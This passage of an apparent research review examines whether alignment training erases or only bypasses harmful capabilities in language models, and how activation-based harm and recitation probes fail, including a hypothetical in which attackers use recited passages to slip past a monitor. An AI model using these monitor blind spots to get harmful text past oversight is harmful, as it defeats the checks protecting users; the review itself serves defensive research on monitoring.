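In an earlier study, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about toxic text by looking at activations in GPT-2 medium, a small and now old base model. They trained a probe to separate toxic from non-toxic online comments, then searched the MLPs for neurons whose output directions were similar to the probe's. These neurons made swear words and insults more likely. Subtracting the output direction of one of them from the last layer's activations lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

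The researchers then applied DPO, with about 24,000 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations available for training. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the weights hardly changed, including those of the toxic neurons. Tiny changes across the earlier layers added up to a shift in the residual stream, so the incoming activations matched the toxic neurons' keys less well and those neurons responded more weakly. When the researchers made seven of the neurons easier to trigger, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above where it had started. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without erasing it.

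*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) later found that this explanation covered only a small part of the effect. It took several pre-DPO models and gave only their toxic neurons their post-DPO activations. This produced between 2.5% and 24% of the full reduction in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the reduction must involve other neurons. The finding corrects the account of how DPO suppresses toxic text, but Lee and colleagues' evidence that the ability to produce it survived still stands, at least for GPT-2.

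GPT-2's weights hardly changed, while Orgad and colleagues argue that alignment training reorganizes how a model produces harmful answers. Both could be right, because small changes to many weights can alter which weights a particular answer depends on, just as they altered which neurons responded in GPT-2. The two studies also measured different things, since a model can continue a sentence with a swear word without complying with any request.

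### How toxicity appears in a model's activations

In *Aligned Probing* (2026), Waldis, Gautam and colleagues studied how the activations of more than 20 OLMo, Llama and Mistral models relate to the toxicity of the text they generate. They gave the models 22,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, generated 25 continuations of each, and used a commercial classifier to score the toxicity of every text. They then trained linear probes to predict those scores from each layer's activations, and measured success by the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

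In six base models, the probes predicted the prompt's toxicity best, with a correlation of up to 0.83 from activations recorded over the prompt. The correlation reached 0.72 for the continuation's toxicity, predicted from activations recorded over the continuation. It reached 0.67 when the probes used the prompt's activations alone to predict how toxic the worst continuation would be. That last correlation could mean that the models represent toxic text before writing it, or that the probes detected toxic prompts, which tend to lead to toxic continuations.

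The correlations peaked in the first third of the layers and then declined. Lee and colleagues found some of their most toxic neurons much later, in layer 19 of 24. Waldis and colleagues suggest that the lower layers hold detailed information about toxicity, which the upper layers turn into words. The probes predicted toxicity that depends on context, such as a threat, less well than toxicity that depends on single words, and the signal for some context-dependent kinds peaked in later layers. A monitor that reads only the earliest layers might therefore detect profanity better than a politely worded threat.

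Less toxic models tended to encode the prompt's toxicity more strongly. For toxic prompts, a model's toxicity correlated as strongly as −0.89 with how well the probes could recover the prompt's toxicity from the continuation's activations. Instruction tuning may account for some of this, because instruction-tuned models were both less toxic and better at encoding the prompt's toxicity. On toxic prompts, the worst continuations from instruction-tuned models averaged a toxicity score of 0.33, compared with 0.62 for base models.

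Waldis and colleagues tested for a causal link by skipping layers 2 to 10 of a base OLMo model, one at a time. This usually made the output more toxic, especially skipping layer 7, which strongly encoded the prompt's toxicity. They conclude that information about a prompt's toxicity helps a model avoid toxic output. The test supports this only weakly, because skipping a layer removes everything the layer computes, and they tried it on only one model. Removing only the information about toxicity would be a more direct test.

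## Whether recited and composed harm depend on the same weights

Editing weights by loss curvature removes most recitation, and pruning can remove many harmful answers. Using both methods on one model would show whether recited and composed harm depend on the same weights, but no published study appears to have done this. Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025) came closest in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*. They traced toxic completions in GPT-2 XL, a base model, to what they call "toxic memories" in its early MLPs, but these may not be memorized passages.

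### Tracing toxic completions in GPT-2 XL

Das and colleagues wanted prompts that look innocent but lead to toxic text. From RealToxicityPrompts, they kept about 1,298 prompts that had a toxicity score below 0.5 but whose 25 continuations averaged above 0.5. They then used causal tracing, a method that earlier researchers had applied to stored facts. It compares three runs of the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the researchers record every activation and the probability of the toxic next token.
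2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to some of the prompt's words at the input, which usually makes that token less likely.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the clean activation at one layer and position.

The indirect effect of an activation is the amount of probability that returns when the researchers restore it:

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

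If the toxic token has a probability of 0.40 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.25 in the restored run, the indirect effect is 0.15, or half of the drop caused by the noise.

When researchers trace a fact, they add noise to its subject, such as "The Space Needle". A toxic completion has no obvious subject, so Das and colleagues split each prompt into phrases and added noise to the one that a commercial classifier rated most toxic. For most prompts, the average indirect effect was highest in the first six layers.

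The early layers may not be specific to toxicity, though. The noise enters at the input, so restoring an activation just above it can undo much of the damage before it spreads, whatever the next word is. Das and colleagues do not report tracing harmless completions for comparison.

They next edited the MLPs with MEMIT, which changes the weights so that a chosen key produces a new value. The key was the most toxic phrase in the prompt, and the new value was either the first word of a harmless continuation or a stock refusal. The table shows the results of using the refusal and editing several layers at once.

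| Layers edited | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.86% | 78.19 |
| Random layers | 28.61% | 106.06 |
| Random layers among the first 15 | 37.37% | 133.00 |
| Layers chosen by causal tracing | 53.42% | 105.63 |

Editing random layers removed far more toxicity than editing the traced layers, at almost the same perplexity. If the traced layers stored the toxic completions, editing them should have worked best. But some of the extra reduction came from breaking the model. GPT-3.5 rated the coherence of a sample of outputs at 2.73 after random edits and 3.29 after traced ones, and one randomly edited model wrote "prompts" over and over. Perplexity on the prompts may not reveal this damage, because it measures how well a model predicts the prompts, not how well it writes.

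Tracing was more useful for deletion, in which the researchers lowered the probability of the toxic token without supplying a replacement. On about 100 prompts, deletion in the traced layers left 22.25% of outputs toxic, with a coherence of 3.82, compared with 19.41% and 3.69 for random early layers. Deletion in the traced layers therefore produced slightly more coherent but also slightly more toxic text, which is weak evidence that those layers hold the toxic completions.

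Even a clear localization would not have shown that the model was reciting training text. Das and colleagues use "memory" to mean an association between a phrase and the token that follows it, and a model also needs such associations to compose abuse. They report no comparison between the completions and training text. Their edits also targeted only the first toxic token, because when they tried targeting whole completions, the edited model often wrote nonsense.

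Some of the completions may still have been recited. The prompt in Das and colleagues' sample trace, "if you grab a woman by the", is close to a widely reported remark from the 2016 American election campaign. GPT-2 XL could have been repeating a phrase that appeared many times in its training data or composing a crude sentence of its own. RealToxicityPrompts took its prompts from real web sentences, so researchers could compare each completion with the original ending. Das and colleagues leave the connection between memorization and localization to future research.

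### A crossed experiment

A double dissociation, in which each of two interventions impairs a different ability and spares the other, would be better evidence. Orgad and colleagues found one between refusing harmful requests and producing harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of harmful requests after they pruned the weights it uses to produce harmful answers. When they pruned the weights it uses to refuse instead, it refused only 6% and had a harm score of 0.73.

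If an edit stopped a model from reciting memorized harmful text but not from composing new harmful text, the two might depend on different weights, or recitation might simply be easier to disrupt. Finding a second edit with the opposite effect would be stronger evidence for different weights, because recitation being easier to disrupt could not explain both results.

Researchers could test whether recited and composed harm depend on the same weights by applying two existing interventions, the curvature edit and harmful-answer pruning, to separate copies of a model. They would then test each copy on recited harm, composed harm, harmless recitation and harmless composition, scoring toxic and hazardous text separately. OLMo-3-7B is a good candidate because its training data and intermediate checkpoints are public, and pruning separates its harmful answers from its other abilities after alignment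 training. The curvature edit would need new settings, since Merullo and colleagues tuned it on OLMo 2.

A model of this size may have memorized few harmful passages. Researchers could add some, as Huang and colleagues did with harmless texts in Pythia. They could, for example, train two copies of the model, ideally before alignment training, and insert one set of abusive passages into the first copy's data and another set into the second's. Each passage would then be memorized by one copy and new to the other, so differences in topic or vocabulary could not explain the results. Inserted weapons instructions could contain made-up quantities.

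To measure the damage, researchers could take passages that the unedited model recited or composed and calculate how much each edit raises the average loss per token. Call that rise D. The damage specific to harmful text is then:

harm-specific damage to recitation = D(recited harm) − D(harmless recitation)

harm-specific damage to composition = D(composed harm) − D(harmless composition)

Suppose the pruning raises the loss by 1.2 on composed harm, 0.3 on recited harm and 0.1 on both kinds of harmless text. Subtracting the 0.1 leaves harm-specific damage of 1.1 for composed harm and 0.2 for recited harm, so recited harm barely depends on the pruned weights. If both figures were about 1.1, the same weights would matter for both.

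Researchers who measure only loss could miss that an edited model can still produce the same text another way, so they should also generate text from each edited copy, ideally using several versions of each prefix. After Merullo and colleagues applied their curvature edit to OLMo 2 7B, its output exactly matched an average of 6.6 tokens of a memorized passage, but 13.3 when they perturbed the position of the prompt.

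The next table shows the results expected under each arrangement of the weights. Under every arrangement, the curvature edit should reduce harmless recitation, the pruning should leave it intact, and harmless composition should largely survive both.

| Arrangement | Curvature edit: recited harm | Curvature edit: composed harm | Pruning: recited harm | Pruning: composed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
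| Separate routes | Large drop | Little change | Little change | Large drop |
| Partly shared: recited harm also needs the weights behind harmful answers | Large drop | Little change | Clear drop | Large drop |
| Partly shared: composed harm also needs the weights behind recitation | Large drop | Clear drop | Little change | Large drop |
| One shared route | Similar to composed harm | Similar to recited harm | Similar to composed harm | Similar to recited harm |

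Other recent work addresses only related questions. Orgad and colleagues compared harmful answers with factual recall but did not measure recitation, while Merullo and colleagues compared recitation with factual recall but did not test harmful text. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) connects curvature with refusal, but it changes a model's activations, not its weights.

### Evidence for separate weights

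The weights that Orgad and colleagues pruned for harmful answers barely overlapped with those they found for trivia questions. In OLMo, factual recall and recitation are similarly sensitive to the curvature edit, so the weights for harmful answers might also overlap little with those for recitation.

Orgad and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of 1,000 weights that share 20 have an index of 20/1,980, or about 0.01. An index near zero is unsurprising here, because each set contains a tiny fraction of the model's weights and the method excludes those that matter most for harmless instructions. The overlap between different types of harm is more informative, since chance would not produce it.

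Pruning different weights can also have similar effects on behaviour. Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal in Llama in two ways, with similar behavioural effects, although the two sets of pruned weights overlapped by only 0.02%. They also found that pruning the weights for one harm-related ability could affect another, even though the two sets of weights were almost entirely different. Low overlap between the weights for recited and composed harm would therefore be weak evidence that the two are separate without a test of what pruning each set does.

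The location of the weights also gives some support for separation. In Llama, pruning only the first half of the layers lowered the harm score from 0.67 to 0.41, close to the 0.35 from pruning all of them. Pruning only the second half left it at 0.67. The curvature edit worked best in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo 2 7B, well into the second half of the model's layers.

However, this comparison is between two different models. Merullo and colleagues also chose those layers because editing them suppressed recitation best, so recitation may depend on other layers too. Studies of GPT-Neo and Pythia traced memorized passages mainly to the lower layers, and weights in Llama's lower layers also matter for its harmful answers. In the two Qwen models, pruning either half alone left harm scores above 0.6, so harmful answers are not clearly localized to one half of those networks.

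A better reason to expect some separation is that the pruned weights seem to affect how a model responds to forbidden requests. A model that continues a tract from its title and date has received no such request, so it may not depend on them. Another result from Llama also suggests some separation. Orgad and colleagues put invented conversations in the prompt, in which an assistant had answered harmful questions. The pruned Llama's harm score was 0.001 with no such examples and 0.245 with 16, slightly above the unpruned model's 0.218.

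The pruned weights may therefore matter less once the input already contains harmful text, as it does a few sentences into a recited manifesto. If so, pruning could stop a model from starting a harmful passage but not from continuing one. The pruned Qwen models never scored above 0.05 in this test, even with 256 examples, so the effect may be specific to Llama or to its size.

### Evidence for shared weights

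Orgad and colleagues found that pruning the weights behind factual recall also reduced harmful answers in all three models they tested. Harmful answers therefore depend on something that factual recall uses. Factual recall depends much less on the weights for harmful answers, since pruning those lowered trivia accuracy by only about four points. If factual recall can stand in for recitation, these results are consistent with composed harm also needing the weights behind recitation.

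The curvature edit gives a second reason to expect that arrangement, at least for hazardous text, because it damaged OLMo's recall of facts as well as its recitation. A model needs exact facts to produce hazardous instructions, whether it recites or composes them, but it needs few to compose new abuse.

Both arguments use factual recall as an imperfect substitute for recitation. BalancedSubnet removed most of the memorized Dolma passages from OLMo 2 7B and left its factual recall almost intact, so the model does not need all the same weights to recite passages and to recall facts. Orgad and colleagues also suggest that factual recall may share low-level language circuits with many other abilities, so the factual pruning could have reduced harmful answers by damaging language in general.

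Recited and composed hazardous text seem more likely to share some weights, through recalled facts, than to use entirely separate ones. For toxic text, existing results fit either separate weights or some sharing. Complete sharing looks unlikely for both kinds of text because so much ordinary text survives the curvature edit, but this is an inference from harmless text.

### What could produce a false result

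Memorized text is highly predictable, which can make the weights that produce it look unimportant. The pruning method scores weights by the gradient of the loss. For one token, the gradient with respect to that token's own output score is −(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. A memorized token with p = 0.99 gives a gradient of size 0.01, and a composed one with p = 0.5 gives 0.5. If researchers scored weights on a mixture of recited and composed harm, the choice of which weights to prune would depend mostly on the composed passages.

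A model can keep reciting memorized text after moderate damage because it predicts each token with high confidence. In Pythia 2.8B, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found average odds of about 6,600 to 1 for the top token on memorized text and 7 to 1 on other text. If an edit divided both odds by 7.4, the model would still recite the memorized text, with odds of about 890 to 1, but on other text the top two tokens would be almost equally likely. This could be mistaken for evidence of separate routes, even though the edit had damaged both equally. To rule this out, researchers can compare recited harmful text with equally predictable harmless recitation, and repeat the test with stronger edits.

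The weights that help a model recite one memorized passage may also help it recite others. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2024) tested methods for finding the neurons behind memorized text, and even the successful methods picked out neurons that were not specific to a single sequence. An edit meant to stop a model from reciting a harmful tract might therefore also stop it from reciting a software licence. Without the harmless recitation condition, researchers could mistake a general loss of recitation for one specific to harmful text.

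An edit can also lower a harm score by making the model incoherent on harmful subjects only. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights that Llama used to explain why requests were harmful, its harm score fell to 0.03, but the coherence of its answers to harmful requests also fell, from 0.72 to 0.23. The low harm score therefore may not mean that Llama had lost the ability to produce harm. Its trivia answers remained coherent, so a test of general fluency would have missed the damage.

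The comparison also depends on the strength of each edit. Pruning for harmful answers raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by about 4% in Llama and 8% in Qwen2.5-14B, while the curvature edit raised OLMo's perplexity on a different text collection by 20%. At those settings, the curvature edit might seem to affect composed harm only because it did more damage overall. Researchers could avoid this by adjusting both edits until each raised the loss on harmless composition by the same amount.

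Refusal creates a different problem. The usual recitation test gives the model the start of a document, while the usual test of composed harm makes a request that the model may refuse. Pruning makes refusals more common, so composed harm could fall while recited harm stayed the same, only because the prompts differ. Researchers could avoid this by presenting both kinds of text as plain documents to continue. Another common way to prevent refusal is to force the model to begin its answer with a harmful opening, but this could trigger recitation if the opening came from a real text.

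Some edits may also change when a model produces harmful text without removing its ability to do so. Tests of longer conversations in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) suggest that its edit against harmful instructions only bypasses this ability. If pruning works the same way, recitation of harmful text that survives pruning would not prove that recitation and composition use different weights.

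Recited and composed harm might share weights in a base model but depend on different weights after alignment training. This training teaches a model how to respond to requests, and Orgad and colleagues found that harmful answers became much easier to prune after it. Web documents memorized in pretraining might still depend on the same weights as before. Running the crossed experiment on successive OLMo-3-7B checkpoints would test this, though pruning the earliest ones cannot remove most harmful answers without also damaging factual recall.

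Finally, one output can contain both recited and composed text. A model might open with two sentences from a manifesto, add a paragraph of its own and finish with a memorized slogan. Giving the whole output one label would obscure any difference between the routes. Labeling individual token positions could avoid this, and *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) does so within memorized passages. In Pythia 2.8B, an intervention applied only at the truly verbatim positions suppressed recitation almost as well as the full version (an exact-match score of 0.097, compared with 0.085). It also did less damage to other text, with a perplexity of 22.38 instead of 24.69.

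Researchers could label harmful outputs by checking every run of tokens against the training data, then calculate the loss separately for the recited and composed parts. The first composed tokens after a recited run would need their own category, because the model generates them with the memorized text still in its input.

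## Whether harm probes detect recited text

Editing a model's weights can show what its recitation of harmful text depends on, but a harm probe monitoring the model in use can read only its activations. Whether the probe catches a recited passage depends on which property of those activations it has learned to detect. No published study appears to have tested a harm probe separately on recited and composed harmful text, so the answer has to be inferred from how probes work and where they are known to fail.

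### How developers build harm probes

The simplest harm probe is linear. It multiplies the activation vector xⱼ at each token position by a learned weight vector w, then averages the results over all n tokens:

f = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

probability of harm = σ(f + b)

Here b is a learned constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The monitor raises an alarm when the probability exceeds a threshold τ. If f + b is 2, the probability is 0.88, which sets off an alarm at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

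*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind adapted this design for a commercial model. The team recorded activations at one layer near the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash and trained probes to separate prompts seeking help with cyberattacks from harmless prompts, including some chosen because they were hard to tell from attacks. A probe adds almost no computation, because the model already computes the activations.

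Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens works badly on long inputs. Suppose a 1,000-token text contains a 50-token harmful passage that scores +4 per token, while the other 950 tokens score −1 each. The average is (200 − 950)/1,000 = −0.75, so the text looks harmless. A probe that takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens gives +4. Kramár and colleagues tested several designs that pick out the highest-scoring tokens or windows, and these worked better on long prompts than averaging did. The same change should help detect one memorized slogan in a page of otherwise ordinary output.

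They also combined the probe with a slower check by a language model. The combined system accepts an input if the probe's score is low, blocks it if the score is high, and uses the language model only for scores in between. It needed the language model for less than 10% of inputs and still missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone. But the language model never sees inputs with low scores, so if a probe gives recited harm a low score, replacing the language model with a better classifier won't help.

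These probes, whose design informed the ones Google now runs on Gemini, examine only the user's prompt. Kramár and colleagues leave probes on the model's output to future work. Prompt probes are weak at detecting recitation because the prompt may contain only a title and a date.

If developers train an output probe on harmful and harmless responses collected by sending requests to a model, the model will probably have composed most of the harmful ones, leaving few recited examples in the training data. Some researchers instead train probes on human writing, such as the online comments that Lee and colleagues used. Those comments may include passages the model has memorized, but nobody labelled those passages as memorized.

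### What a harm probe could respond to

A transformer's activations depend only on its weights and the tokens so far. Apart from tiny rounding differences, they are the same whether the model has just generated a passage or a user has pasted it in. A probe can therefore respond to the text and to any effect memorization had on how the model processes it, but not to the act of reciting.

A probe that detects a dangerous topic should fire on a recited passage once the topic appears. It might even fire on the prefix, if the title is famous enough for the model to connect it with the contents. But it would also fire on a historian's account of the same text.

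A probe that detects wording would catch crude abuse but could miss a tract written in academic language. If it relies on phrases typical of harmful requests, such as "how to make", it could also miss a recited weapons manual, because a manual gives instructions without asking for them.

A probe that detects the user's intent, even perfectly, can miss the recitation of harmful text. A prefix taken from the middle of a document contains no request. If a user pastes in a quotation to ask where it comes from, the probe would correctly classify the purpose as harmless, even if the model went on to recite the rest of a harmful passage.

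Finally, a probe might detect how the model itself has classified the material, either as harmful or as something to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, showed that these are different signals in three chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. The researchers compared the activations at the last token of the user's message with those at the last of the chat markers that follow it. For each position, they measured whether a request's activations h were closer to the average for refused harmful requests or to the average for accepted harmless ones:

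s = cos(h, μ refused harmful) − cos(h, μ accepted harmless)

Here, cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and a positive s means that the request resembles harmful requests that the model refused. When the model wrongly accepted harmful requests, s was usually positive at the end of the message but negative at the last marker. When it wrongly refused harmless requests, the pattern was reversed. The activations therefore mainly reflected harmfulness at the end of the message and refusal a few tokens later.

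To test whether the harmfulness and refusal signals had different effects, the researchers took harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights", and added a question about whether the request could cause harm, to which the right answer is no. When they pushed the activations along the harmfulness direction, the model tended to answer that the request was harmful. When they pushed along the refusal direction, it still answered "No", which is also how a refusal begins.

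A probe that detects refusal is poorly suited to detecting recited harmful text, because a model that recites a harmful passage has by definition not refused. The refusal signal also forms largely at the markers, which testers often leave out when they give a model the start of a document to continue. Without the markers, Llama 3 refused only 58.9% of harmful requests, compared with 96.0% with them.

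The harmfulness signal is more promising because it doesn't depend on how the model responds. It persisted under some jailbreaks, and fine-tuning the models to accept harmful requests barely changed it. A detector built on it did as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text. But all of these tests gave the model an instruction that could be classified as harmful or harmless. The direction of the signal also varied between categories of harm, so a direction learned from requests for malware might transfer poorly to a racist tract, even if the model weren't reciting it.

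### How well harm probes generalize

Recited passages would be a new kind of input for most harm probes, and probes often do badly on new kinds of input. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last-layer activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models. Each probe's training data combined one set of harmful questions with Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same sets.

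The researchers then tested the probes on three datasets not used to train them. Two contained only harmful requests, and the probes detected between 0% and 43.4% of them, depending on the model and the training set. On the third, which contained only harmless requests, accuracy was 79.2–95.2%. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points overall, although some of the drops on harmless requests were as small as 4 points. The probes mainly failed by misclassifying new harmful requests as harmless.

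To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of requests while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the originals wrongly flagged 63–92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content, accuracy recovered to between 82.7% and 100%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40–80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. On familiar data, a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored 84–100%, so a high score on such data is weak evidence that a probe has learned what harm is.

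A probe like this could easily miss harmful text that a model recites from memory. It failed when the requests came from a different collection, and switching from requests to memorized documents is a larger change. It might still catch passages full of trigger words. These figures are closer to a worst case than to an estimate for deployed monitors, though, because each probe was trained on only two datasets. Kramár and colleagues trained on more varied data and found that variety was necessary for broad generalization.

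Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, found nearly the opposite problem. He tested whether probes could separate harmful from legitimate requests on the same subject, such as deploying a piece of malware and analysing it for an authorized investigation. He wrote no attacks. Language models generated the candidate pairs, and Schwarz reviewed them by hand, kept 450, and used 70 of those in the main test.

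Schwarz measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across five models, probes trained on broad sets of harmful and harmless requests scored 0.996–0.999 on similar data, but only 0.701–0.860 on the matched pairs. At the thresholds chosen on the original data, they caught 94.3–100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 68.6–98.6% of the legitimate ones (69 of 70 for Llama).

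Refitting the thresholds on other matched pairs still left the average of the two error rates at 22.9–32.9%. Three other types of probe blocked fewer legitimate requests but caught only 20.0–67.1% of the harmful ones. Classifiers that used only the words of the requests also lost accuracy, so the problem isn't specific to activations.

Probes that respond this strongly to a topic would probably fire both on a recited weapons manual and on a news report that quotes it. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that probes miss recitations, while Schwarz's suggest that they detect plenty but raise too many false alarms. The training data may explain the difference. In the three models where Schwarz trained new probes on matched pairs, the probes could distinguish harmful text from harmless text on the same subject. The activations therefore contained the information, but training on broad data had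 not taught the earlier probes to use it. So a developer worried about recited harmful text should include it in the training data, along with harmless writing on the same subjects.

Both studies tested requests, not recited passages or other model outputs. A probe that reads the output seems more likely to detect harmful recited text. In base models, Waldis and colleagues' probes tracked the toxicity of continuations from the activations recorded over them, though the study did not separate recited continuations from composed ones. An output probe will probably catch openly abusive text after a few sentences, but it is much less certain to catch a calmly worded tract, or any text from its first sentence alone.

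A developer can also probe a different model from the one that wrote the text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) introduces a probe for another task, checking whether an answer follows from the documents supplied with it. A second model reads the finished answer without generating anything, and the probe uses that model's activations. A harm probe built this way would treat recited and composed text alike, at least if the second model had not memorized the passage too. However, this method requires an extra model run for every output, and the user may already have read the text by the time the check ends.

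### Whether activations reveal recitation

A different kind of probe could target recitation itself, whatever the text is about. In *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, Slonski (2024) reported that a single neuron in Pythia 1B could separate memorized tokens from others with 99% accuracy.

Slonski collected 100 memorized samples, including speeches, Bible passages, licences and song lyrics, and paired each with a similar text that the model had not memorized, such as a famous speech with an obscure one of similar length and style. This gave 10,000 labelled tokens, half of them memorized. Slonski then ranked the model's neurons by how far apart their average activations were for the two groups, relative to the spread within each group. The 99% figure comes from the best neuron in the tenth layer's MLP. Because the search covered thousands of neurons and Slonski describes no separate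 test of the best one, the true figure may be somewhat lower.

Slonski then labeled two million tokens of ordinary web text using another neuron in the same layer, chosen because it gave the most reliable results, and trained larger probes on these labels. The probes reached 99.9% accuracy, but this mostly measures how well they agree with the neuron that supplied the labels. They also reached nearly 100% on a balanced set, in which the memorized and new texts came from the same kinds of source, and this is better evidence that they detect more than genre.

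#### Errors on stock phrases

Slonski also looked for the probe's mistakes among sequences it classified as memorized even though the model predicted them badly, with an average loss above 2. Of 1,000 such sequences, 79.2% were mostly memorized but had a few unpredictable tokens, such as a new company name in a standard web template. Another 10.6% were calls to action like "Click here to", and 7.4% were disclaimers. The model had not memorized these calls to action and disclaimers, but they closely resembled phrases that appear all over the web. The percentages describe only this unusual group and are not the probe's overall error rate.

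Extremist writing has stock phrases. A probe that mistakes familiar phrasing for recitation might therefore label a newly composed paragraph as recited if it strings together common slogans.

Earlier text can also mislead the probe. On a scale from 0 to 100, new speeches normally scored 0.2 in layer 9. When Slonski placed five memorized speeches before them, the first 20 tokens of the new speeches scored 52.0, although the model's predictions hardly changed. The score usually fell back to zero after those tokens. If a model recited part of a manifesto and then continued in its own words, the first sentence it composed might therefore look recited to the probe.

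Repetition, by contrast, lowers the recitation score. When the input already contained five exact copies of a memorized speech, the speech's score in layer 15 fell from 98.6 to 40.8, while its score on a separate repetition probe rose from 2.5 to 100. The model could copy the text from its input and apparently relied less on memory. A recitation probe might therefore miss a harmful passage if the user had already pasted in all of it.

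#### Recitation or predictability

Slonski chose the memorized samples partly because the model predicted them with very high confidence, so the two groups differed in predictability, and a probe could have learned that difference. Chen and colleagues found that memorized tokens become highly predictable well before a model's final layer, so the information is available at the layers such a probe reads. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that memorized examples also tend to shrink easily under file compression, which means they are simpler or more repetitive than other text.

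Slonski anticipated part of this objection. The non-memorized samples included repetitions, recalled facts and simple patterns, which a model also predicts confidently. One activation tracked confidence in general (its correlation with the probability of the model's top choice was about −0.7), and Slonski avoided using it to label tokens. The probe also fired on the stock phrases when the model's predictions were poor, which counts against predictability as the whole explanation.

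A later version of the probe makes the problem harder to rule out. To reduce the errors on stock phrases, Slonski replaced the label 1 for memorized tokens with a value based on loss:

label = (1 − min(loss, 2)/2)²

A memorized token with a loss of 0.2 gets a label of 0.81, and one with a loss of 1 gets 0.25. The average score for the misclassified tokens fell from 0.91 to 0.27, while the average for correctly classified ones fell only from 0.94 to 0.82. But this training rewards the probe for tracking predictability within the memorized group, and a recitation probe is supposed to avoid confusing predictability with recitation.

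Slonski obtained some causal evidence by subtracting the probe's direction from the activations. The loss on memorized text rose to about the level of new text, while the loss on new text barely changed. When completing the phrase "one day live in a" from Martin Luther King's best-known speech, the model predicted "house" instead of "nation". However, an automatic search had tuned the strength of the subtraction to produce this pattern of losses, which makes the clean separation less surprising.

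The better test is to compare the model with one that has seen less of the text. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* does this for each token:

ω = log p(token, target model) − log p(token, reference model)

If the target gives a token a probability of 0.98 and the reference gives it 0.95, ω is only 0.03, because the token is easy to predict. If the reference gives it 0.02, ω is 3.9, and the target must have learned something specific. Scores from two versions of Pythia 2.8B predicted which positions in Pythia 6.9B gained most from training on the text, with an AUROC of 0.95. The model's own confidence scored 0.48, no better than guessing. Confidence alone is evidently a bad measure of how much a model's prediction depends on training on a particular passage, so a recitation probe that reads only confidence should fail this test.

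The comparison uses output probabilities, so it doesn't show that activations carry the same information. The researchers used it to derive an activation probe that works without the reference model and triggers a correction when it fires. They judged the probe by how much recitation the correction prevented, and warn that its decisions are not true labels of memorization. On Pythia 6.9B, the share of passages recited fell from 89.31% to 6.96%. In a fine-tuned Qwen model trained on each personal record eight times, 84% of the records remained recoverable. Either the probe or the correction had failed on heavily repeated text, a category that would include a widely copied manifesto.

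In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested more broadly whether a linear probe can tell if a text was in the training data. They compared each probe with a classifier that saw only the text, and checked that probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. For Qwen2-7B on Wikipedia text, the probe's AUROC peaked at 0.78, well above the text-only classifier's. For Tulu 3 on two sets of post-training examples, the AUROC was only 0.553 and 0.605 near the last layer.

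These modest figures don't contradict Slonski's, because a model memorizes few of the texts it trains on. They suggest that activations reveal strong memorization much better than they reveal whether a text was merely in the training data. The Wikipedia result should be read with some caution because the training texts were older than the others, and a probe could pick up signs of their age that a simple text classifier misses.

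The evidence for recitation probes still comes from few models. Slonski used one small Pythia model. Dentan and colleagues, whose classifiers sorted memorized text by its attention patterns, used three larger Pythia models. Neither study included harmful text as a category or tested a chat model after alignment training.

### A hypothetical monitor

A harm probe can have a good overall score and still miss most recited harm. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 harmful outputs, 900 are composed and 100 are recited. A probe that catches 95% of the composed outputs and 40% of the recited ones would catch 89.5% overall.

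| Harmful outputs | Number | Caught | Missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composed | 900 | 855 | 45 | 95% |
| Recited | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 895 | 105 | 89.5% |

Recited text makes up a tenth of the harmful outputs but 57% of the misses. A developer who saw only the overall detection rate of 89.5% might decide that the probe was slightly weak and lower its threshold a little. If only ten in 1,000 harmful outputs in the test set were recited, the overall rate would be about 94.5%, and the failure would be very hard to notice. The overall rate also holds only if users behave as they did in the test. If attackers noticed that recited passages got through, and half of all harmful outputs were then recited, the probe would catch 67.5% of harmful outputs.

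#### A test set that would expose the failure

The test needs a separate result for each of the four groups of text from the crossed experiment on weights (recited harm, composed harm and their harmless counterparts). One hundred recited passages would be enough to reveal a detection rate as low as 40%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With ten passages, the margin would be about 30 points.

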